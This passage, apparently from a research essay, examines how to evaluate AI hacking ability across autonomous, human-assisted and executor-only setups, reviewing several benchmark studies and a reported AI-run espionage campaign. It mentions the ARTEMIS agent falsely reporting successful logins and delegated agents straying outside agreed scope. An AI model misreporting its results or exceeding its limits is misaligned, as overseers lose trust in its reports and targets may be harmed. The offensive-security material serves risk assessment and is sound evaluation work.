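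The amount of testing required rises quickly with the number of hints. The median assisted tester intervened 44 times, which gives more than 17 trillion possible combinations of hints to keep or remove. Shah's program samples combinations instead of trying them all, but each sample would still require several continuations of an attack that can last for hours. In practice, evaluators would have to choose a few messages that look decisive and test only those.

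They must also decide what the person does after the missing hint. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method for ordinary conversations that changes one of the model's replies and then sends the user's later messages exactly as recorded. In a hacking run, the next recorded message might be "now use the server you just took over", even though the model has not taken one over. The message would make no sense, and it would reveal that the server was vulnerable.

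Evaluators could instead restart the model from just before the hint and let it continue with no further human input. Comparing these runs with ones where the model gets the hint and no other help afterward would measure the hint's effect on an otherwise autonomous run. Evaluators could also have a new tester of similar skill take over from the same point. The new tester might give the same hint ten minutes later, so this comparison would show how much the original message mattered when a competent person was available anyway. It is closer to ordinary assisted work but much more expensive. The original tester can't fill this role because they already know how the attack succeeded.

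### Is the pair the real unit?

Some researchers think evaluators should judge the human–AI team as a whole. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing AI alone guides developers towards replacing people, and that testing human–AI teams would encourage systems that complement people. Luo and colleagues call the human–AI pair "the operative unit of analysis".

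There is also a philosophical argument that dividing the credit makes no sense. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, we can't assign each a quantitative share of a single event. A tester who chooses the target and a model that writes the exploit seem much like the bricklayer and the mortar mixer.

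Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, add that the proposed measures of causal contribution give conflicting answers. If lightning starts a forest fire that a careless smoker might have started anyway, one measure ranks oxygen above lightning because nothing burns without oxygen. Another ranks lightning higher because it came closer to being enough by itself, since forests full of oxygen rarely catch fire. There is no obvious reason to prefer one measure to the other.

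Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply in *Degrees of Token Causality* that people do think of the causes of single events as a matter of degree, and that doing so helps scientists decide which causes to concentrate on.

Lewontin's argument is a strong objection to the Shapley split, but it does not apply to the two gains, HA − H and HA − A. These compare situations that evaluators can create, such as the same kind of tester with and without the AI, and do not divide anything. Lewontin wanted scientists to study how the outcome changes across combinations of causes, and the results of the three arms show this on a small scale. Baron and colleagues also accept that how much difference something made is a real quantity, and object only to treating it as a degree of causation.

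Advocates of team evaluation also need to test people and AI separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes the team as the unit of measurement, and then asks whether the model helps a person do the task "better, faster, or more safely". Answering that requires measuring how people do without the model. Luo and colleagues could tell that the pair did better than either alone because they also tested people and AI separately.

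A Shapley split deserves less weight when the interaction is larger. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) describes a case where dividing the credit is reasonable, in which a particle accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force separately and add them up. If a person and a model worked like that, the interaction would be zero and each one's share would be its success rate when working alone. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the interaction was 0.50 out of a success rate of 0.65, so most of the credit for reaching internal systems was divided by the rule that each side gets half of the interaction. A study that reports a Shapley split should therefore also publish H, A and HA.

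## Comparing scores from the two arrangements

Some studies report separate scores for runs with and without a person. Either kind of run can score higher, so the difference may not be the effect of the person. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI agent with a human helper solved three times as many tasks as an autonomous version of the agent. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found that its autonomous system succeeded more than four times as often as PentestGPT, whose commands a person carried out.

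These results don't contradict each other, because the person did a different job in each study and other things changed as well. Readers need to check what else differed between the two sets of runs before using such a pair of scores to judge how much human execution raises or lowers performance.

### When a person helps but software executes

AutoPenBench has 33 tasks, of which 22 are simple exercises and 11 are targets with publicly documented vulnerabilities. The autonomous agent solved 7 tasks (21%) and the assisted agent solved 21 (64%). Both used GPT-4o and had the same limits of 30 steps per exercise and 60 per target.

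Software ran the commands in both versions. The person broke the goal into sub-tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task by itself and then wrote a report, which the person read before choosing the next one. In one published example, the person tells the agent to explore the system for a weak configuration that would give it higher privileges. In another, the person tells the agent that it made a mistake with a particular program, is not yet root, and should correct the mistake.

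The person therefore supplied a plan and pointed out errors that the agent might not have noticed. Execution was the same in both versions, so it can't explain any of the 14 extra successes.

Human help made the most difference on the real vulnerabilities, where the agent went from one success to eight. The autonomous agent found all of these targets on the network but identified the right weakness in only about half of them. It tended to rely on a port scan's description of a service instead of examining the application behind it. The assisted agent identified the weakness every time. An instruction to keep looking could plausibly help an agent that stops looking too early.

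Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The assisted agent solved all six exercises that the autonomous agent had solved, and seven more. Even if it failed to exploit the one real vulnerability that the autonomous agent had exploited, it would have succeeded at 15 tasks that the autonomous agent failed, and failed one at which the autonomous agent succeeded. If the help made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.0005. Results for individual tasks are less reliable. The autonomous agent failed one task in the main test but exploited the weakness in four of ten repeats.

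But the gap also reflects a change in the software. After each sub-task, the harness emptied the assisted agent's working memory and kept only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped because the agent had less irrelevant text to read. An autonomous agent could clear its memory in the same way, so the gap on the 14 tasks may overstate the person's contribution. Two more sets of runs would separate the effects. In one, the agent would divide the task itself and clear its memory after each part. In the other, a person would supply the sub-tasks and the agent would keep its full memory.

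### When the tasks and the rules differ

*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on CTF puzzles from a 2023 competition and describes a human-in-the-loop workflow and a fully automated one. GPT-4 solves 11 of 21 puzzles in one table and 12 of 26 in another, and a reader could easily take these for the scores of the two workflows.

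The score of 12 out of 26 clearly comes from the automated workflow, in which GPT-4 could run commands in a Linux container, use reverse-engineering tools and check whether a flag was correct. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 30 rounds per attempt.

The human workflow is harder to classify because the paper describes it in two ways. In the introduction, a person copies the puzzle into a chat, runs the script that the model writes and returns any error messages. The model fails after three wrong outputs in a row. This workflow is close to an executor-only run. In the methods section, the person also gives hints, asks leading questions and corrects the model, which makes the run human-assisted.

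It is also unclear which workflow produced the 11 of 21. The table's caption labels the results fully automated, but the table is in the section on the human-in-the-loop workflow. The text of that section attributes GPT-4's score to the automated workflow but Claude's score, from the same table, to the human-in-the-loop evaluation.

The methods section partly supports the caption. It describes a test in which six models received one standard prompt and no human feedback, and the graders gave some recognition to correct explanations even when the flag was wrong. The table records explanations in the same way. But Shao and colleagues write that their automated framework could not assess explanations, so a person must have read the answers. The table also marks one answer by the model DeepSeek as correct only after it received a small hint, a brief instruction specific to that puzzle to generate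 an image with its Python code.

The score of 11 out of 21 may come from a third arrangement, in which a person pasted a standard prompt into a chat window, checked the answers and occasionally gave feedback. The paper does not make this clear, so the figure can't be cited with confidence as a score for either workflow.

Even with a reliable label, the two scores would not be comparable. The 21 puzzles leave out an easy ten-point puzzle and all four web puzzles, which the models could not reach in the human-in-the-loop evaluation. GPT-4 solved at least one web puzzle in the automated workflow, so it solved at most 11 of the 21 puzzles that the tables share. The choice of puzzles could therefore explain the entire apparent lead of 52% over 46%, or hide a lead for the other arrangement.

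The number of attempts also affects the score. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three tries and an 89% chance in ten.

Shao and colleagues conclude that human feedback can greatly reduce failures. Their individual examples make this plausible, but the total scores don't demonstrate it. In the competition, eight student teams that used ChatGPT and could give it hints solved an average of 6.1 of the 26 puzzles. The best team solved 12, the same number as GPT-4 in the automated workflow. The teams mostly started with the easiest puzzles and may not have tried all of them, so this comparison doesn't show that their help was useless either.

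The teams gave the person different roles. One team told ChatGPT, "I am simply a vessel to provide you information", and offered to do only menial tasks such as running a program. Another team gave it specific instructions based on the team's own understanding of a puzzle. The competition counted both approaches as solving puzzles with a language model.

### When everything changes at once

The 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues had much clearer operator rules. It compared the older, operator-run PentestGPT using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with the newer autonomous version using Claude Opus 4.8. Without the memory feature that the researchers added in other runs, the results were:

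| Target | Operator-run system | Autonomous system | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the result of a standard test for small samples. On Tr0ll, two of the five runs failed. If the system made no difference, any of the ten possible pairs of runs would be equally likely to fail. Only one pair puts both failures in the operator-run system, so the probability is 1 in 10. On Bob, one of the four runs failed, and it could equally have been any of them, so the probability is 1 in 4.

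If the results on the two targets are independent, the probability of getting both patterns by chance is 1 in 40. The sub-task scores also favor the autonomous system, which completed all 14 steps in every run. The operator-run system completed seven steps on Bob, and nine and seven on Tr0ll. The difference between the two systems is probably real, but three failed runs are too few to estimate its size reliably.

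The model, the harness, the memory design and the executor all changed together, so more runs of the same two arrangements would not show what caused the difference. With two versions of each, there are 16 possible combinations, and the study tested two of them. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't attribute the improvement to any one factor.

Their transcripts suggest that the operator was not the main problem. In one failed run on Tr0ll, the agent found a file whose name was the password but tried the decoy text inside the file instead. In the other, it mistook an address that led to a web page for a memory address. On Bob, it treated a written description of a vulnerability as exploit code. In each case the model misread useful information that a program running the same commands would also have returned.

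The memory design is a more plausible contributor. The operator-run system kept only about 40 messages of its conversation, and in the second Tr0ll run it re-analysed a recording of network traffic as if for the first time. That run still ended with the misread address, so better memory alone might not have made it succeed.

### When a person runs only the baseline

Papers on newer autonomous systems often use PentestGPT as the baseline. *AutoPentester* (2025), for example, calls PentestGPT semi-manual and compares its automated framework with it. In such comparisons, help from the person running PentestGPT can raise its score, but the rules that person must follow can just as easily lower it.

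Li and colleagues tested APT-Agent on seven services of Metasploitable 2, with ten runs for each service. They compared it with PentestGPT and with Script Kiddie, an earlier autonomous system, using GPT-4o for all three. They also removed two of APT-Agent's components to see how much each contributed.

| System | Who executed the commands | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| APT-Agent | Software | 59 of 70 (84%) |
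| APT-Agent without command repair | Software | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| APT-Agent without its log of earlier attempts | Software | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| APT-Agent without either | Software | 38 of 70 (54%) |
| Script Kiddie | Software | 34 of 70 (49%) |
| PentestGPT | Person | 13 of 70 (19%) |

Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, contains thousands of ready-made modules, and language models often invent module names that sound right. APT-Agent's command repair compares the last part of an invented name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the closest match. It also fills in required settings that the model left out.

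An expert operator might make the same repairs by hand, like Ben in the port-scan example. But the person running PentestGPT could only copy and paste or enter simple prompts that followed PentestGPT's own feedback, without using expert knowledge. This restriction kept the operator's skill out of the score, but it also meant that the other system had software that made knowledgeable repairs, while PentestGPT's operator was not allowed to make any.

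Removing both components shrinks APT-Agent's lead over PentestGPT from 46 runs to 25. The rest of the lead could come from other features of the harness, from the executor or from the stopping rule.

The two systems had very different stopping rules. APT-Agent could use up to 30 iterations in each of three stages, while a PentestGPT run counted as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions. It is unclear from the paper whether copying a command and its output counted as an intervention. If it did, the limit was extremely strict, since APT-Agent averaged between 4.6 and 17.3 iterations per run, depending on the service. If only the extra prompts counted, the limit was milder, but APT-Agent still had no comparable limit. A count of how many of PentestGPT's 57 failures came from this rule would make the comparison much easier to interpret.

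The systems were tested with the same model and target, but they differed in how long they could keep trying, although Li and colleagues describe the conditions as identical.

PentestGPT's 19% in Li and colleagues' study is a poor guide to its performance in general. In Lovelace and colleagues' study of the same practice machine, Metasploitable 2, the operator-run PentestGPT broke in on all five runs. It had a newer model and could use any weakness on the machine, whereas Li and colleagues tested each service separately and required the system to retrieve a file. Both results are fair for their own tasks, but a later study could not use either as a fixed baseline.

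*AutoPentest* compared its new system with a baseline in which a person used ChatGPT through the ordinary chat window. On three HackTheBox machines, both completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks, with the new system slightly ahead. Both used GPT-4o, and all three machines were newer than the model's training data.

The similar scores don't show that execution makes no difference. The automated system also had a separate planner, specialised agents, web search and a library of reference documents. These may have helped about as much as the person at the chat window did, or neither may have helped much.

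Automated runs can also involve a person. By default, *AutoPentest* asks its user to approve each shell command. If the user declines, the agent receives a message saying so and has to continue without that command's output, so a single refusal makes the run human-assisted.

### Steps, minutes and dollars

Even when both systems succeed, comparing their efficiency requires units that mean the same thing in both arrangements. On Metasploitable 2, the operator-run system in Lovelace and colleagues' study needed an average of 2.4 steps and the autonomous system needed three, but Lovelace and colleagues warn that the two counts are not comparable. The operator-run system's steps are reasoning cycles, in which the model reads the latest output and updates its plan. The autonomous system's steps are decisions by the Supervisor, and the Executor can use its tools several times after each decision.

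Other studies define a step differently. In AutoPenBench, a step contains one action, which the model takes after summarising its progress and planning what to do. In *APT-Agent*, an iteration consists of choosing a stage, running its commands and interpreting the result. A limit of 30 steps therefore doesn't allow the same amount of work in both studies.

The number of commands sent to the target is a better common unit, although a model can put many commands into one script. Studies could report the numbers of commands, model calls and tokens together, so that readers can see whether a system does less work or only groups the same work into fewer steps.

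Comparing times raises a similar problem. On Bob, the operator-run system spent 155.8 minutes on reasoning alone, while the autonomous system took 26.7 minutes from start to finish. The first figure excludes the time spent running commands and the operator's typing and copying. If the operator spent two minutes typing and copying in each of the 32 cycles, that would add 64 minutes. The omission doesn't change which system was faster here, because the incomplete time is already longer.

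The difference between reasoning time and total time matters when results are close. If one system takes 30 minutes of reasoning and another takes 40 minutes in total, either could be faster overall. Speed also depends on the hardware that runs the models. Kimi ran on a university service and Claude on a commercial one, so the 155.8 minutes partly reflect the hardware.

The cost figures in *AutoPentest* leave out labour. The automated runs cost $96.20 in total, nearly five times as much as the $20 month of ChatGPT Plus used for the manual method. But the subscription price is the same however many runs someone does with it. If an operator costs $50 an hour, a little over an hour and a half of manual work would close the $76.20 gap.

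Whether to include wages depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hobbyist may care only about the subscription price, while a company that pays its testers needs the full cost. If wages are included, the automated figure should also cover the time people spend setting up the system, approving commands and checking the results.

Limits can also cause a run to fail because it was slow. A wall-clock limit on an operator-run test counts the time the operator spends typing. A limit on the number of commands avoids this, but doesn't stop a single scan from running for an hour, as happened in AutoPenBench. Evaluators could limit both the number of commands and each command's running time on the machine, without counting the operator's handling time.

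### When someone fills in the failed steps

Sub-task scores show how far each system got, so they seem to avoid some of these problems. But their meaning depends on what happens after a failed step.

In the study by Isozaki and colleagues, the operator gave the model the correct command and its outcome when it failed a task, and the run continued. Suppose a machine requires ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one. With failed steps filled in, the model will complete eight of the ten on average and score 80%. To break into the machine without help, it must complete all ten in a row:

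0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Its end-to-end success rate is therefore only 11%. A study that ends the run at the first failure would produce a third number. If p is the chance of completing each step and n is the number of steps, the average share completed before the first failure is:

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) ÷ n

For the same model, this comes to 36%. The table compares the three scores for a ten-step machine if the steps are independent.

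| Chance of completing each step | Score with failed steps filled in | Score if the run ends at the first failure | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 76% | 60% |

Real steps are not independent, and the average alone doesn't determine how often a model will finish. A model that completed only the same eight of ten steps in every run would score 80% on the checklist and never break in. A model that completed every step in 80% of runs and none in the rest would have the same checklist score and an 80% success rate.

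Llama completed 43% of the tasks in Isozaki and colleagues' benchmark but no machine from start to finish, which is not surprising. The shortest machine has four tasks, and a model with an independent 43% chance of completing each one would finish all four in about 3% of runs. Across all 13 machines, the expected number of complete break-ins would be about 0.06.

Allowing more attempts at each step can raise the score further. Isozaki and colleagues allowed five attempts for most tasks. A model that succeeds in 28% of independent attempts will complete a step about 80% of the time if it gets five attempts. An autonomous system with the same ability would complete the step about 48% of the time if it got only two.

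These rules also make it risky to compare the 2023 and 2024 studies of PentestGPT's method. GPT-4's 52% in the 2023 chat-window experiment looks only a little better than Llama's 43%. But if the earlier study stopped at the first failure on each machine, as Isozaki and colleagues report, a high score was harder to reach. Its machines had an average of 14 sub-tasks. Under that rule, a model would need a 91% chance of completing each sub-task to average 52% on a machine with 14 of them. On the other hand, one success in five runs was enough for credit, which makes a high score easier to reach. The two percentages therefore don't measure how much better one model was than the other.

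Lovelace and colleagues did not complete failed steps for the model, so when their operator-run system completed seven of 14 steps on Bob, it had got that far by itself. If the operator does complete failed steps, a score of 50% could include several late steps that the model completed only after the operator had done the hard part in the middle.

AutoPenBench's progress figures are also hard to compare because they cover only failed tasks. The autonomous agent completed an average of 39% of the steps in the tasks it failed, and the assisted agent completed 53%. But the autonomous agent failed 26 tasks and the assisted agent failed 12, so the averages cover different sets of tasks. If a solved task counts as 100%, the averages are about 52% and 83%, which is a fairer comparison because both cover all 33 tasks.

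### Changing only the executor

None of these studies isolates the effect of human execution:

| Study | Who executed the commands | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gioacchini and colleagues | Software in both arms | Sub-tasks and corrections from a person, memory |
| Shao and colleagues | A person in one workflow, software in the other | Puzzles, tools, attempts, possibly hints |
| Lovelace and colleagues | A person in the older system, software in the newer one | Model, harness, memory, limits |
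| Li and colleagues | A person for PentestGPT, software for the others | Harness, command repair, stopping rule |
| *AutoPentest* | A person for ChatGPT, software for the new system | Planning, tools, reference documents |

There seems to be no published study that changes only the executor, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed in a paper on another subject. Lovelace and colleagues propose running two or more models through a single autonomous framework. That would show how much the model matters, but not how much the executor does.

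To measure the effect of who executes the commands, an evaluation would need to use the same model version, prompts, harness, targets and limits in every run. The harness would pause each time the model proposed a command. In one set of runs, a program would send the command to the attacking machine. In the other, a human operator would read the command on a screen, type it and return the output. The harness would shorten and store the output in the same way in both sets, and the prompt would not indicate who was executing the commands.

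The first comparison should use command-line targets. If a task needs a graphical program that the software can't control, using a human operator gives the model an extra tool as well as changing who carries out its instructions. The effect of the extra tool is worth measuring in a separate test.

Operators also work more slowly than software. During the delay, a login session may expire or a temporary password may change. In a third arm, software could wait as long as an operator typically takes before executing each command. Comparing this arm with the faster software arm would show the effect of delay, and comparing it with the operator arm would show the effect of everything else the operator does.

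A fourth arm could allow the operator the exceptions from the 2023 protocol, such as fixing outdated commands and summarising what appears on a screen. Comparing it with the strict-operator arm would show how much those exceptions affect scores. A model should score about the same with the strict operator as with the slow software, because it would nearly always receive the same text. It could well score higher with the looser operator, especially if it often uses outdated commands.

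Showing that two arms are about equal takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%, evaluators would need about 94 independent runs in each arm. For a difference between 45% and 55%, they would need about 390. At half an hour per run, the larger test would take the operators in one arm 195 hours. Evaluators would need even more runs if results from the same operator resemble each other.

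Testing single commands instead of whole attacks would take less work. Evaluators could take a few hundred commands that a model has already proposed, restore the machines to their state before each one, and have the software and several operators each execute it. They could then compare the text that would go back to the model. Some output, such as response times, will vary between any two executions, so the software should run each command twice to show how much variation is normal.

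If the operators' reports differ no more than the two software outputs do, having a person run the commands probably has little effect on the score, apart from the effect of the delay. If the reports differ more, the evaluators will know which commands led to the extra differences. They can then continue the attack from those points with each version of the output and check whether the result changes.

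## Which questions about risk each arrangement can answer

Developers and governments run hacking evaluations to help decide such things as whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Even an accurate score doesn't help if the test arrangement is suited to a different question. For example, if a company is worried that criminals will leave an AI system running overnight to attack thousands of firms, it will learn little from a test in which a person types every command.

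| Question about risk | Design that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a model attack alone, cheaply and many times over? | Autonomous runs, with costs and failures reported |
| Does it make a novice more dangerous? | A trial that gives the AI to some novices, chosen at random, and withholds it from the rest |
| Does it make an expert more dangerous? | The same trial with experts |
| Can it plan an attack that it cannot yet carry out? | Executor-only runs next to autonomous runs at the same targets |
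| Do a product's safeguards hold? | Any of these designs, with the safeguards on and then off |

### Attacking alone, cheaply and often

An attacker who has automated an attack can repeat it for the price of running the software. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then:

expected cost per success = c ÷ p

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

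Suppose a run costs $30 and succeeds 10% of the time. A success then costs $300 on average, and ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one. If an operator paid $50 an hour spends eight hours on each run, the average cost per success rises to $4,300. A study with operators can estimate the success rate for its own arrangement, but it can't show what an automated attack would cost or how many attempts an attacker could afford.

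It is optimistic to assume that repeated attempts are independent. A model that overlooks the same weakness every time gains nothing from repetition, and a defender who notices the first attempt may block the second. Evaluators therefore need to carry out the repeated runs, as AISI did at Zero Energy.

A failed autonomous run is harder to interpret because the same model might have succeeded with a better harness.

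### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours' work, and only the first ten hours of each agent's work counted. Every valid finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty.

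The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that starts sub-agents for particular jobs and a separate module that checks findings before submission. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

| | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
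| Professionals, average | 6.9 | 61.2 | About $60 |

The mixed version came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much per hour as a person. The study's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. Both versions still cost less per point than the professionals. Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version cost about $3.40 per point, the mixed version $6.20 and the professionals $9.80.

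Those figures exclude the cost of supervising the agents. A researcher watched every session, ready to end it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Paying one supervisor $60 an hour would roughly double the cost of the mixed version. That higher figure is the better estimate of what a legitimate test costs, but a criminal could do without the supervisor, so the lower figure is the better guide to risk.

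GPT-5's ranking against the ten professionals depended heavily on the harness. It outscored five of them inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none inside a simpler agent called CyAgent.

ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.82 on average. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS could send a sub-agent to investigate and carry on scanning. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS would have lost this advantage if an operator had been copying text for a single conversation.

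Because ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical programs, it failed to break into a Windows machine that most of the professionals had entered through a remote-control screen. It reported some minor misconfigurations there and moved on. The same weakness led it to claim that it had logged in to systems with default passwords. The server had returned "200 OK", but ARTEMIS had been sent back to the login page, as anyone looking at a browser would have seen at once.

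Elsewhere, working from the command line helped ARTEMIS get into an old server that the professionals gave up on. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page, but ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to skip the security check.

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four of them. With hints, it found each one at least once, and the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. They made only one attempt per weakness at each level of hint, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

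The comparison as a whole was small too, and it used models from 2025. The professionals had ten hours for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and the IT staff approved actions they would normally have blocked. The comparison is good evidence that an agent could compete with professionals on a real network, but weaker evidence that it could have done so against defenders trying to stop it.

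### Making a person more dangerous

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than similar people do without it, so measuring it requires a group without the AI. Autonomous runs can sometimes set a lower limit on uplift. If a model breaks into 60% of targets on its own and novices without it break into 5%, a novice who starts the model and doesn't intervene gains 55 percentage points. This assumes that the novice can get a working harness and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

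A low autonomous score does not put an upper limit on uplift, because a model that never finishes an attack by itself may still help a capable person finish one, for example by explaining an error message.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, included an early attempt to measure uplift directly. The study had 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experienced in offensive security. They first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both internet access and Meta's Llama 3 405B. The study found no significant uplift.

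All the volunteers used the model second, so its effect can't be separated from those of practice, tiredness and any difference between the challenges. Giving half of them the model first would have separated these effects. The sample was also small for detecting subtle effects. A trial with 31 people in each arm, scored pass or fail, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 35 percentage points and would often miss a smaller one. The model is also more than two years old, so the result is out of date.

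The 2026 experiment by Yu and colleagues had a proper control group and found a large uplift. But all 40 participants had penetration-testing experience, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI would help novices.

Competitions provide larger samples but weaker study designs. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a CTF that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025, in which AI-assisted and human-only teams faced the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

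AI may help weaker teams more, but there is no sign that the organisers assigned it at random, and teams that choose to use it may differ in other ways. At Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, but the company does not claim that the agents explain their ranking. The gap between teams with and without AI may also shrink at the top because strong teams start to run out of challenges.

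Researchers running a trial also have to decide what the control group may use. Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". In a survey accompanying their experiment, Yu and colleagues found that 95.2% of 167 practitioners had used language models for penetration testing in the past year. Comparison with a control group that has no AI measures what AI in general adds, so measuring what releasing one more model adds would require giving the control group the best model already available.

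### The case for executor-only runs

If a model fails an autonomous test on a machine with a graphical console, it may have failed to work out what to do, or it may have worked that out but been unable to click the button. Running the same test with a strict operator can separate these explanations.

| | Autonomous run fails | Autonomous run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Executor-only run succeeds** | The plan was good enough, and the tools or harness probably held the model back | The model can plan and carry out the attack |
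| **Executor-only run fails** | The model probably could not plan the attack | The attack probably needs speed, many attempts or support from the harness |

The top-left result is the most useful for forecasting. If a model needs only a better way to control a screen, a software update could supply it without changing the model. An evaluator who relied on autonomous runs would record a failure and might be surprised if the model succeeded a few months later.

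Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Its evaluators also try to allow for the tools that others are likely to build around the model. Human-in-the-loop results can help here, because a person working with the model is an easy substitute for a tool that nobody has built yet.

Operators can also reach systems that a harness can't, such as an industrial control computer with no network connection. This setup resembles a real threat, an employee at the machine following a chatbot's instructions. To study that threat, an evaluator should choose ordinary employees as operators, because an expert would carry out the instructions better than they would.

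### The case against them

Apart from that employee, it is hard to name an attacker who works like an executor. A novice would misunderstand some of the instructions, an expert would ignore the bad ones, and a criminal group with an autonomous agent would have nobody typing commands. An executor-only score measures what happens when an expert carries out instructions but is not allowed to use their own judgment, and no attacker has a reason to accept that restriction.

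The arrangement also hides speed and parallel work, which are much of what worries people about AI attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include the main AI developers, says that the operator's skill and availability limit human-assisted attacks. Autonomous systems could attack many targets at once without stopping, but an executor-only run is still subject to the operator's limits.

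An expert can also prevent mistakes without breaking any rule. ARTEMIS mistook "200 OK" for a successful login. An operator who tried the same password in a browser would have reported a login page, which would have prevented the error. A novice might also have seen the page but might not have known which details to report.

These objections rule out using an executor-only score to estimate how dangerous a model is in practice. They are much weaker if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model's plan would work, provided the score is paired with an autonomous run against the same target.

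### Why the bias can run either way

A model working alone can achieve more than an executor-only result suggests, even when a person's help raises the success rate per run. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs with an operator, who fixes small problems and can use graphical programs, and in 25% of runs without one. If the operator has time for two runs a day and the software completes twenty, the model averages 0.8 successes a day with the operator and five without.

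| | Success per run | Runs per day | Chance of at least one success in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an operator | 40% | 2 | 64% |
| With software | 25% | 20 | 99.7% |

The operator-run study overstates the model's ability in a single attempt and understates the danger from a day of autonomous runs. If those runs tend to fail for the same reason, the chance of at least one success in a day will be lower, but it would still be 68% if they amounted to only four independent attempts.

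Slow execution can lower the score of a single run as well, for example when an attack depends on sending thousands of requests.

For a novice's attack, the bias is again uncertain. The expert operator carries out instructions more accurately than a novice would, which raises the score. But a novice can notice a name on a web page, give up on a hopeless approach or ask a friend, and a strict operator isn't allowed to do any of these. Evaluators can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its size and direction depend on the target and the attacker.

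### How people use these systems

The survey by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of which arrangement is closest to ordinary work. Of the 159 respondents who used language models for penetration testing, only 8.8% relied mainly on a chat interface, although copying commands out of a chat window was the normal method in 2023. Most of the others used agents that can run commands themselves, and general coding agents such as Claude Code were the most popular at 54.1%.

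Few of them left the agent entirely alone, however. In all, 86.8% said that their systems still needed some human intervention:

| Human intervention needed | Share of users |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| At key decision points | 69.2% |
| Frequent | 14.5% |
| Continuous | 3.1% |

Sixty respondents mainly gave the AI a goal and some limits and let it plan and carry out the work, but 46 of these reported that it needed some intervention. Three-quarters of all users substantially checked the AI's output before building on it.

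Yu and colleagues recruited respondents through security communities, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. A bigger problem for judging risk is that the respondents were testers, who have reasons to intervene that criminals lack. Among those who delegated whole goals, the most common complaint (43.3%) was that the AI strayed outside the agreed scope or safety limits. One respondent described slowing down automation because current models were too aggressive, which might not bother a criminal.

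There is less evidence about real attackers, but one case is well known. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

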